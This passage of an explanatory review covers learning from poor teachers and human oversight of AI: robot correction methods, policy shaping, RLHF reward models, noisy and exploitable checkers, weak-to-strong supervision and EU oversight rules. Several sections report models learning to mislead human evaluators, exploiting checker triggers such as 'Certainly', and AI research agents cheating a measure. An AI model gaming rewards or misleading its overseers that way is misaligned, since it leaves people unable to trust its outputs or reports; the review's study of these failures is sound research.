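A bonus creates a problem if the learner keeps only one value estimate. Suppose a robot knocks over a can, a person sets it upright, and the robot then grasps it for a reward of 1. The robot could have grasped the can immediately if it had approached carefully. In this example, the discount factor γ is 0.9, the bonus b is 0.5, and the robot has learned to set the can upright as the person did.

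| Step | Task reward only | One estimate with the bonus | Q-OIL's optimistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp the upright can | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set the fallen can upright | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Knock the can over | 0.81 | 1.26 | 0.81 |
| Approach carefully instead | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

With one estimate, the bonus raises the value of setting the can upright to 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4. The value of knocking it over then becomes 0.9 × 1.4 = 1.26, which is higher than the 0.9 for approaching carefully, so the robot learns to knock the can over to get the bonus for setting it upright.

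Q-OIL prevents this by keeping two estimates:

Q_task(s, a) ← r + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

Q_opt(s, a) ← r + bonus + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

Each arrow means training moves the estimate towards the value on the right. The robot chooses actions using the optimistic estimate, Q_opt, but both estimates use Q_task for everything after the current step. Setting the can upright still gets its bonus, while knocking it over is worth only 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the robot prefers the careful approach.

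A much smaller bonus can cause the same error. The study used γ = 0.99, at which any bonus above 0.01 would make knocking the can over look better in this example. Q-OIL's usual bonus in simulation was 0.025. Real takeovers also last many steps, and the bonuses from all those steps would add up in a single estimate.

The experiments support this reasoning. Teegavarapu and colleagues varied the bonus from 0.01 to 0.5, and Q-OIL's success rate stayed stable. With a single estimate, the success rate fell as the bonus grew. On a small grid where they could inspect every value, the single estimate spread the bonus to all the squares the learner had visited, and the learner got stuck before reaching the goal.

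The small bonus also limits the harm from a bad correction. Near the goal, the 0.025 bonus is worth about two and a half steps, so once the robot's task estimate is accurate, it might choose a human action that is slightly slower than its own, but not one that wastes ten steps.

### Why the bonus fades

The bonus applies only when a person performs the action. Suppose a person has set the can upright 10 times and the robot has since done it 90 times in the same way. All 100 examples train the optimistic estimate, Q_opt, but only 10 include the bonus, so the average bonus is a tenth of b. Q_opt therefore moves closer to Q_task as the robot takes over the work.

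The learner samples its training examples uniformly from everything it has stored, so the bonus's overall influence depends on the share of stored steps that people controlled. If people control 2,000 of the first 10,000 steps and none after that, the share is 20% after 10,000 steps, 10% after 20,000 and 2% after 100,000. The single-arm experiments on a real robot ran for up to about 10,000 steps, which is too short for the bonus to disappear unless people hardly intervened.

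Q-OIL also has a small imitation term, which does not fade in the same way because its weight stays at 0.1. Teegavarapu and colleagues argue that the bonus leaves no lasting bias, but their argument doesn't cover imitation, so a repeated human mistake could still slightly bias what the robot learns. One reason to keep the term is that they found it made learning faster and more consistent on the longer of the two tasks with real people.

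### Results with people and real robots

When the four participants supervised the simulated robot, Q-OIL performed best of the six methods and needed the fewest interventions. HG-DAgger learned something useful but relied too heavily on imitation. HIL-SERL and RLIF did not learn the tasks within the 8,000 or 12,000 steps available. HIL-SERL has mastered difficult tasks with more training, so this result mainly concerns learning speed.

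One person supervised a real robot arm on three tasks: putting a pen in a bowl, unbuttoning a shirt and inserting a peg. Q-OIL achieved success rates 10–50% higher than the other methods with almost 30% less human effort. It also averaged 90% more successes per 1,000 steps. Because there was only one supervisor, these figures don't measure how much results vary between operators.

Teegavarapu and colleagues also used Q-OIL to improve a large pretrained model controlling two arms. The model stayed fixed, and the learner added small corrections to its movements. They compared Q-OIL with BC+RL, which had been the best of the other methods.

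| Task | Method | Completed the whole task | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | BC+RL | 0% of 30 trials | 25.2% |
| Put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | Q-OIL | 50% of 30 trials | 18.1% |
| Pour coffee beans from a test tube | BC+RL | 30% of 10 trials | 23.8% |
| Pour coffee beans from a test tube | Q-OIL | 70% of 10 trials | 10.7% |

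The backpack result is a large difference. The coffee result is only seven successes against three, which could easily be chance.

The most direct test of weak teachers was again in simulation. Teegavarapu and colleagues varied the skill of the policy that supplied the corrections, from one that succeeded 42–58% of the time, depending on the task, to one that always succeeded. With perfect corrections, most methods learned well and HG-DAgger was competitive. Q-OIL's lead was largest with the weakest teacher, although its performance also depended on the quality of the corrections. Even that teacher succeeded about half the time, so the test didn't cover teachers whose typical action is worse than a random one.

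### People who do not know the robot

All eight participants in the original study were familiar with controlling robots remotely. Their corrections were noisy and often slow, but they understood the tasks and could usually complete them. The study therefore shows what competent people do under awkward conditions, but provides little evidence about people who don't know what the robot should do.

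Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *BlenDAgger* that the corrections in human-in-the-loop research usually come from a few skilled operators, often the researchers themselves. They recruited 14 novices, who rated their experience of controlling a robot arm at 0.5 on average on a scale from 0 to 5. On a task that involved scooping almonds into a bag, a robot trained with HG-DAgger on the novices' corrections did worse than it had before the corrections, and never completed the whole task in testing.

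Smith and colleagues' own method mixes the person's movement with the robot's during a takeover, giving more weight to the person when the robot is in an unfamiliar situation or the person pushes hard. With this method, the robot improved on both tasks when novices corrected it, but still less than when trained demonstrators did. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the novices, because they used a 3D mouse while the trained demonstrators used a virtual reality controller. Neither method had a task reward for rejecting bad corrections, so the result doesn't show how novices would do with Q-OIL.

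Novices may also be poor judges of their own help. In the tunnel study by Jiang and colleagues, novices rated their confidence in their interventions at 7.0 out of 10, about the same as experienced operators at 6.8, while people with intermediate experience gave only 4.2. Yet some of the novices' interventions left the robot worse off than if they had done nothing. The confidence ratings come from only 19 of the 27 participants.

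*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) uses data from 27 people, apparently the same ones, to train a simulated supervisor that predicts where a novice or an expert would send the robot. A similar model for robot arms would let researchers test methods such as Q-OIL on unskilled teachers before recruiting any. But the tunnel study had only 11 novices and five experienced operators, and a model based on so few people could easily misrepresent the typical novice.

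## When the human's judgement is the reward

A robot trained with Q-OIL can recover from a bad correction because it still earns a reward for finishing the task. The learner in Mandel and colleagues' simulation could likewise drop bad suggestions because its score showed which ones were bad. When a person's approval is itself the reward, the learner has no independent sign that the person is wrong. The harm from the person's errors depends mainly on whether they are random or follow a pattern that the learner can exploit.

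### Approval as evidence

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping* (2013), studied an intermediate case. Their learner receives a task reward, but a teacher also labels some of its actions "right" or "wrong". The learner treats these labels as evidence about which action is best. Let C be the probability that a label is correct, and D the number of approvals an action has received minus the number of disapprovals. The probability that the action is right is then

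C^D / (C^D + (1 − C)^D)

With no labels, the probability is 50%. Each approval multiplies the odds by C/(1 − C), and each disapproval divides them by the same factor. If C = 0.6, an approval multiplies the odds by 1.5, so after five net approvals they are about 7.6 to 1, a probability of about 88%. The odds depend only on the number of approvals minus the number of disapprovals, so 15 approvals and 10 disapprovals give the same odds as five approvals and no disapprovals.

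A less reliable teacher has to give many more labels. At C = 0.6, a right action gains a net approval about once every five labels, so it takes about 25 labels to reach 88%. At C = 0.55, it takes about 100. At C = 0.5, labels don't change the odds, so the learner stays at 50% however many the teacher gives.

That holds only if the learner knows C. Suppose it assumes C = 0.7, but the teacher labels at random. After 25 labels, a 15 to 10 split would make the learner 98.6% sure of its conclusion, yet random labels split at least that unevenly more than 40% of the time. Griffith and colleagues tested wrong estimates with a simulated teacher whose true C was 0.8. Assuming 0.55 lost most of the benefit of the feedback. Assuming 1 sped up learning in their two small games, but they warn that overestimating C can lead to a worse policy, especially when feedback is rare.

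The formula also assumes that the teacher knows the right answer and that errors arise independently on the way to the learner. A tutor who sincerely believes in give-away hints breaks this assumption. After 20 approvals, a learner that assumes C = 0.6 assigns a 99.97% probability to the give-away hint being right. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) acknowledge in a footnote to *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* that someone who misjudges an action once may well misjudge it again.

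Only the task reward can correct such a mistake, and it does so slowly. The learner multiplies the probabilities it gets from the task reward by those it gets from the human's approvals. If it assumes that only one of two hints is right, pupils' results would have to favour the other hint by more than 3,000 to 1 to outweigh those 20 approvals.

People judged moves reasonably well in a small game. Cederborg and colleagues had 26 people label moves in videos of Pac-Man, and set C to 0.7. Learners that used these labels averaged 462 and 413 points on two boards over 1,000 games, compared with 426 and 354 without labels. The researchers collected the labels before training and never changed them, and every learner would eventually have mastered the boards from the task reward alone.

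### Judging actions and suggesting them

In *Newtonian Action Advice*, Krening and Feigh (2019) compared judging a program's moves with suggesting them. They asked 24 people to train two programs to rescue an injured person from a maze while avoiding radiation. One program used policy shaping, and participants praised or criticised its moves aloud. The other took spoken directions: up, down, left or right. Both programs also learned from the same task reward.

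The program that took directions earned more reward, completed the task in fewer steps and needed less training time. Participants found it less frustrating and more intelligent, and they gave both programs about the same number of inputs.

One likely reason is that a direction carries more information. With four possible moves, a correct instruction identifies the right one, while correctly calling a move "bad" rules out only one. The programs also used the person's input differently. The advice-taking program could continue in the same direction for several steps, and it followed the instruction again whenever it returned to the same place. It dropped an instruction only when the person gave a new one, regardless of the task reward. This works well when the person can see the way through a maze, but a teacher who gave bad directions would have had to notice and replace them.

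People often judge an agent's actions because they cannot suggest what it should do. Someone who could not write a computer program may still be able to run one and say whether it seems to work. Developers of language models rely on this ability when they ask people to rate answers.

### Turning ratings into a reward

Rating every answer by hand would take too long, so developers usually train a separate program, the reward model, to predict people's ratings. Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, describe the standard method. People compare two pieces of behaviour, X and Y, and the reward model assigns them scores r(X) and r(Y) so that

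P(people prefer X) = e^r(X) / (e^r(X) + e^r(Y))

The learner then tries to maximise the predicted score.

Suppose two answers are equally correct, but raters prefer the more confident one 70% of the time. The best-fitting scores then differ by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points, which the learner earns for sounding confident. More ratings from the same people would not remove this bonus.

### Raters with three minutes to decide

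In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes models more convincing without making them more correct. They chose two tasks with known answers so that they could check the raters as well as the models.

In the reading task, the model saw a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question, and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a problem. Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model imitated people who had judged similar arguments without a time limit, and the other imitated the preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers.

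One study had too few human ratings to train a reward model for programming. Evaluators in a pilot had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the study rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This reward's correlation with human evaluations was 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 correlation between evaluators.

Wen and colleagues then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge answers the models gave before and after training, using 250 questions per task. The readers had three minutes per question and could see the passage, while the programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgements, and nobody knew which model had produced an answer.

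| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, untimed judges | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct than before. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. Their error rate also rose by much more than their approval rate, which implies they rejected more correct answers and accepted more wrong ones.

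Error rates rose for most evaluators, including 90% of the programmers. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain the change. The trained reading model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less often. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and some of its faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

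When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for being correct, the models were correct more often and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem. All the evaluators had relevant experience, and Wen and colleagues did not vary the evaluators' skill or time, so the experiment does not show whether more expert evaluators would have resisted being misled.

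Later criticism has weakened the case considerably. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and argue, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, that major bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. In a forum version of the critique, they still say that optimising for human approval clearly creates an incentive to mislead in theory, and that this has already been seen in commercial systems.

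If they are right, the study is poor evidence that ordinary training makes models misleading. It still shows that human evaluators with relevant experience often approved wrong answers.

### Random errors in the reward

Researchers can study flawed judgement more precisely by replacing the human rater with an automatic checker and adding errors to its marks. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model writes several answers to a question and the checker marks each one right or wrong. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely.

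Suppose a checker accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of right ones, at random. Right answers then earn 1 − b on average and wrong ones earn a, so the difference is

J = 1 − a − b

With 40% of verdicts flipped, right answers earn 0.6 on average and wrong ones 0.4. The difference is a fifth of what a perfect checker would give, but it still favours right answers. If both kinds of error are equally common, J equals 2C − 1, where C is the probability in policy shaping that the teacher's feedback is correct. A teacher who judges at random has J = 0, and if J is negative, the model learns to give wrong answers.

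*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of such errors. In one striking result, Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Similarly, in Hou's experiment, random flips harmed training much less than they harmed a single choice among answers.

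Tolerance varies between models, however. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped 30% of rewards, although J was still 0.4. Other experiments in the review found losses of up to 30.7 points, partly because of their training settings. Wrongly accepting answers also seems to do more damage than wrongly rejecting them. In a programming experiment, the model scored 20.8 without errors. With J = 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances.

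### Errors a model can learn to trigger

A model cannot learn to exploit random errors in its reward, because no change in its answers makes them more likely. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) therefore compared random errors with errors that depend on the answer. They trained two small language models to add and subtract decimal numbers. With a correct checker, the models' success rates rose from about 20% to about 90%.

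| Error in the checker | Effect on learning |
|---|---|
| Moderate random errors | Slower, with a similar final result |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower, with a similar final result |
| Rejects every answer in English | Much slower |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right number | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stops improving too early |
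| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapses almost to zero |

Rejecting correct answers mostly delayed learning because the models could still give correct answers in a form the checker accepted. When the checker rejected English, one model learned to answer in Chinese. The other filled its answers with repeated English words, which caused the software to misidentify the language.

The two trigger words had different effects, which is more surprising because the checker treated them identically. A model that begins with "Certainly" can still do the arithmetic properly. But "python" led the model to write what looked like a computer program and then make up its output, so training on that word reinforced a habit that made the answers wrong.

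Egashira and colleagues tested this explanation by using many three-token phrases as triggers. Common phrases that usually appeared in worse answers caused collapse, while those that appeared in better answers caused an early halt because the model soon earned full reward whether or not its answer was right. Rare phrases that appeared in worse answers had little effect because the model produced them less and less often.

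The error rate at the start of training did not predict the result well. In one test, the checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right number. Accepting only wrong answers on one side of the right number halved the range of accepted errors but made the outcome worse, probably because it taught the model to give answers that were too high or too low. A rater who makes few mistakes can therefore be a worse teacher than one who makes many, if those few mistakes are easy to exploit.

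Egashira and colleagues found that occasional correct checking helped. For models that would have stopped improving early, using a perfect checker at every tenth training step mostly just delayed the point at which they stopped. Preventing collapse required using it at every second step. In most cases the model still used the trigger, but combined it with correct reasoning.

Researchers chose those triggers, and errors in ordinary checkers may be harder to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) makes this distinction about faulty software tests, whose errors persist on particular tasks. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which such tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but left accuracy on new problems unchanged. Their review also includes a language-model judge that accepted empty reasoning phrases. After a model was trained against this judge, about 94% of the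 model's outputs were just "Thought Process:".

Wrong answers that the learner tends to give are harmful in a different way. Zhu and Kang replaced correct reference answers with a model's own mistakes, and Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. A correction designed for random errors failed even when it used the true error rates. Similarly, a rater who shares a model's misconceptions cannot correct them, even by reading carefully.

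A tutor who gets bored and presses the wrong button would mostly slow the hint program's learning. But if the tutor approved of any hint that opened with praise, the program would learn to open its hints that way, which might do little harm if the rest of the hint stayed useful.

The harm can also grow as the learner improves, because a weak learner may never produce the kind of answer that fools its rater. Gupta and Joshi report that one checker, working without reference answers, correctly rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. They measured this outside training, but it suggests that a rater may be less accurate on a learner's later answers than on its current ones.

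### Learning from rewards that contain no information

When Shao and colleagues trained the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, its accuracy on a standard set of mathematics problems rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. According to the formula for J, the model should learn nothing from random rewards. Gupta and Joshi add that models from two other families improved little or got worse, and that most of the gain disappeared on a newer set of problems.

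One explanation is clipping, which limits how much a single update can change the probability of each word. With a limit of 20%, a word's probability can rise from 2% to only 2.4%, but from 85% to 100%. Random rewards would then tend to strengthen whatever the model already does most. Qwen2.5-Math often solves problems by writing code, which works well for it, so doing this more often would raise its score. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are.

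Another possibility is that the test problems were in the model's training data. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that meaningless rewards switch the model from reasoning to recalling stored answers. This would explain why the gain shrank on newer problems, but not why some researchers have seen gains in other model families.

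Other researchers attribute the gains to the strength of the model, since a model that is usually right produces few wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows that this cannot be the whole explanation. It describes training two versions of the model OLMo-2, saved at different stages of development, on the same answers with the same random rewards. Both versions were rewarded for the same number of wrong answers, but the outcomes differed, so something about the learner itself must also matter.

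These explanations are compatible, and researchers have not settled how much each contributes. In all of them, the improvement comes from what the model had already learned. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) similarly found that success with scarce data, noisy rewards or rewards that a model generates for itself depended largely on the model's earlier training, and in particular on whether its written reasoning supported its answers.

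A model that improves under a poor rater may therefore have learned little from that rater, so a comparison with training on random rewards is as useful here as the comparison with random suggestions was in the Large Action Task.

### When a student surpasses a weaker supervisor

Burns and colleagues (2023) tested whether a strong model could learn from a weaker supervisor, using a small model to stand in for a human overseeing a more capable AI. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts that a GPT-4-level model, trained only on labels from a GPT-2-level supervisor, recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between them. Burns and colleagues called this weak-to-strong generalization.

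Researchers usually measure it by the performance gap recovered:

(student − supervisor) / (student trained on correct labels − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60% and the student would score 90% with correct labels, a student score of 75% recovers half the gap. Because the student is trained to imitate the supervisor, it can surpass the supervisor only if it learns the correct labels more easily than the incorrect ones.

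A student may surpass its supervisor because the supervisor's mistakes follow no rule the student can easily represent. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes earlier theoretical work showing that a strong student does better than its supervisor when it cannot fit the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping training early can have the same effect, because the student has not yet learned the mistakes. But if a supervisor always marks long answers as correct, the student can copy that simple rule.

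Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work this out exactly for a simple class of students that fit linear functions. Let A be the student's average squared error when it trains on correct labels. The supervisor's error has a part the student can reproduce, P, and a part it cannot, Q. Then

supervisor's error = P + Q

student's error = P + A

The student surpasses its supervisor when Q is larger than A. Suppose the supervisor's error is 5 and A is 2. The student's error is 3 if P = 1 and 6 if P = 4, so the student does better than the supervisor only in the first case. The supervisor's accuracy is the same in both cases, so a developer cannot choose a supervisor by accuracy alone.

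Li and Cai also prove that more unlabelled data is not enough to determine whether a student is better than its supervisor. They construct two situations with identical questions, supervisors' labels and trained students, but different correct answers, so that the student is better than its supervisor in one and worse in the other. Any method that never sees a correct answer must guess wrong at least half the time in one of the two situations. A limited number of correct labels can resolve the uncertainty, and how many are needed depends on how the supervisors differ, not on the size of the student. The proofs cover only linear students, but the problem is unlikely to be easier for large language models.

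Another approach is to discard labels that are probably wrong. *Trust Functions* (2026) warns that confidently wrong labels can destabilise a student model on unfamiliar kinds of question. It proposes using a model's internal activity to predict which of the weak supervisor's labels to trust.

In Anthropic's 2026 report *Automated Alignment Researchers*, AI agents searched for better ways to train a student model of about 4 billion parameters using a supervisor of about 0.5 billion. Two human researchers first spent seven days improving four promising methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Copies of Claude then worked for five more days, a combined 800 hours, and recovered 97% at a cost of about $18,000.

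The 97% result is less encouraging for human supervision than it looks. Anthropic reports that the agents also found unexpected ways to cheat on the measure, and the gain vanished in production, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. The agents could also submit their methods to a server for scoring. Computing the gap recovered requires correct answers, so the search had an independent measure of success even though the student trained on weak labels. A person supervising work that nobody can check would have no such score for comparing methods.

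## Does human oversight of AI need expertise?

A bank employee who reviews an AI's loan decisions rarely has a list of correct answers to check them against. Regulators deal with this mainly by requiring reviewers to be competent. In the experiments with poor teachers, learners improved even when most of the suggestions they received were bad, which seems to weaken the case for requiring competence when the overseer only makes suggestions. An overseer may also choose among actions, stop the system or set its goals, and mistakes in those jobs are much harder to discard than a bad suggestion.

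### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for overseeing high-risk systems between the companies that build them and the organisations that use them. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, builders must enable overseers to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it, halt it safely, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. According to the Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority".

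Neither duty applies yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set them to start on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment and policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also weakened a more general duty, so organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but no longer have to ensure it.

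Article 26 does not define "necessary competence". A hospital could take it to mean skill at diagnosis, knowledge of the software, or the ability to notice when something goes wrong. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, is more specific. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a voluntary self-assessment, asks whether users are "qualified in the relevant domain" and whether operators can halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. It also advises against deploying a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm. An earlier briefing, EDPS (2025), warned that just including a human is unlikely to prevent harmful outcomes.

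### The case for expertise

An overseer has to recognise harm, trust their own judgement over an AI's confident output, and know when to stop the AI. Someone who knows the field should be better at all three, although the advantage may not show while the AI is right.

Two experiments on breast imaging show this. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), 20 trainee radiologists read written case reports with an AI's estimate of the cancer risk and recommended what to do next. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

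| Readers | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Radiologists, moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Radiologists, very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |
| Trainees, early | 77.3 | 45.3 |
| Trainees, advanced | 90.7 | 89.3 |

When the AI was right, accuracy in the first study differed by less than three percentage points between the more and less experienced radiologists, so experience would seem to matter little if you looked only at those cases. When the AI was wrong, the most experienced group was more than twice as accurate as the least experienced, though it still got over half of the cases wrong.

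The advanced trainees hardly lost any accuracy, but their task was probably easier. Every wrong risk estimate was off by at least 33 percentage points, and the cases were invented text with no images to interpret. The study also had no condition without AI, so some of the early trainees' drop in accuracy may reflect the loss of useful advice as well as the harm from bad advice.

### Where expertise falls short

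Misleading advice harms professionals in other fields too. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed public data and found that such advice lowered the performance of both professionals making dermatology decisions and non-experts doing an art task.

Experts can also fail to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, had 105 physicians each treat 60 fictitious patients for an invented disease. An AI labelled half the patients highly sensitive to the drug and the other half less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones recovered, whatever their label. The physicians saw each result immediately.

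They gave the drug to 89% of the patients with the first label and 56% of those with the second. When asked afterwards to rate its effectiveness from 0 to 100, they gave average scores of 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct score for both groups was 50.

The physicians' treatment choices made the labels look accurate. With these treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 48% of the others, only because more of them received the drug. To see that the labels were meaningless, a physician would have had to compare the treated patients in the two groups. In a second experiment, the drug had no effect, and the physicians failed to realise this.

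Anonymous internet users had made the same mistake in an earlier study by the same team. The disease was invented, so medical knowledge was no help. The experiment tested whether medical training makes people better at learning from outcomes, and the training seems to have made little difference.

Training people about AI doesn't fully solve the problem either. In a trial described in NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those whose ChatGPT advice contained planted errors reasoned significantly worse than those with error-free advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

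Experts also make the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared experienced tutors with novices on tutoring decisions, using an AI that was right about 80% of the time. The novices followed the AI more often and accepted more of its errors, but were more accurate overall. In most conditions, people working with the AI did worse than the AI alone. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, which studied the diagnosis of a disorder of the oesophagus, non-experts were more likely than experts to correct a wrong diagnosis after good AI advice.

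An experiment that counts only how many AI errors people resist would give a perfect score to someone who rejects all of the AI's advice. Liu found a milder version of this problem in the art task, where the people who coped best with misleading advice tended to do worse when the advice was correct.

### When the specialist is the weaker party

In a study published in *Science* in October 2026, Microsoft had its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, and a group of physicians work through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), the system was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. The physicians were generalists, so a specialist in the relevant disease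 might have done much better. But a hospital doesn't know in advance which specialist a puzzling case needs, and a specialist overseeing a system that covers all of medicine would lack specialist knowledge for most of its decisions.

Physicians may not make good use of a model that diagnoses better than they do. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access.

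Overriding an AI well also gets harder as the AI becomes more accurate. Suppose an overseer catches 70% of an AI's errors, always replaces them with the correct answer, and wrongly overrides 24% of its correct answers. If the AI is right in 50 of 100 cases, the overseer corrects 35 errors and spoils 12 correct answers, raising the total from 50 to 73. If the AI is right in 83 cases, the same overseer corrects about 12 errors and spoils about 20 correct answers, lowering the total from 83 to 75. The total falls in the second case because there are fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to spoil.

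This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. A missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary second scan, so an overseer who can only order another check may still be worth having. It's much harder to justify letting that person replace the AI's diagnosis.

### Non-experts who added value

People can improve on an AI that is better than they are. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,600 people online to play a game about fighting wildfires. After a short tutorial, each person played ten rounds on a map of 100 squares, putting out one burning square at a time while the fire spread at random.

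An AI scored every burning square from 0 to 1, and the player could choose only squares whose scores were within a margin ε of the best. If four squares scored 1, 0.95, 0.6 and 0.2, a margin of 0.1 would leave a choice between the first two. With a margin of 1, the player could choose any of them. (The program also added a little randomness to the scores.)

At the best margin, players did 29.65% better than people playing without help and 2.31% better than the AI alone, even though they had been much worse than the AI on their own. They may have improved on the AI's play because it ruled out bad moves reliably but was less reliable at ranking the good ones.

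The gain over the AI is small, and it comes from the best of 45 margins in a single toy game. The AI also limited the squares people could choose, which is the reverse of oversight. If it had wrongly given the most urgent square a low score, nobody could have chosen that square.

Mandel, Best and colleagues (2020), in *Using the Crowd to Prevent Harmful AI Behavior*, let non-experts restrict an AI. They returned to Riddle Books, where a hint that suits one wrong diagram may mislead a pupil who has drawn another. Online workers saw a pupil's diagram with a hint and decided whether the hint was reasonable to show. The AI would then be allowed to use only the combinations they approved.

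Most approvals were wrong at first, and a longer tutorial made no difference. The researchers then added hidden checks, such as a fake hint that congratulated the worker on nearly finishing the task and so could never suit a pupil. They discarded the answers of anyone who approved one. In another version, workers also had to explain approvals in writing, but not rejections.

| Method | Approvals that were right | Approvals judged |
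|---|---|---|
| Short tutorial | 27% | 37 |
| Longer tutorial | 25% | 28 |
| Hidden checks, three experiments | 61%, 30%, 24% | 9, 23, 98 |
| Hidden checks and written explanations, two experiments | 87%, 73% | 15, 11 |
| Writing general rules | 41% | 102 |

The samples are tiny, but requiring explanations helped, while extra training did not. Workers were also more cautious when only approvals needed an explanation, approving about 10% of combinations, compared with 33% when every answer needed one. That caution is sensible in a safeguard, since wrongly rejecting a hint usually does less harm than showing a child something misleading.

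In the last method, workers wrote rules about where a hint could apply. For the same payment, they approved 1,246 combinations instead of 269. At the accuracy in the table, about 511 of those approvals would be right, up from 65, and about 735 would be wrong, up from 204. The rules would help find places where a hint might work, but as a safeguard they would let through more than three times as many mistakes.

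Even at the best result, 87%, roughly one in eight approved hints was unsuitable. The experiment also depended on expertise, because educators wrote the hints and the paper's first author judged which approvals were right.

The same paper tested how far ahead non-experts can see harm. In a driving game, 299 workers judged whether a move was safe for a driverless car. At most 6% approved a move after which every available direction led to a crash. When this situation was one decision further away, between 40% and 51% approved the move.

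Debate between AIs is another way to help a non-expert judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues asked people questions about a passage they had not read. Two language models that had read it argued for opposite answers. The judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. By contrast, in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, a single model argued for its own answer, and readers often accepted wrong answers even though they could see the passage. The debaters could support their claims with verified quotations, so debate may help less when the evidence can't be quoted or the judge can't understand it.

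### From poor teachers to poor overseers

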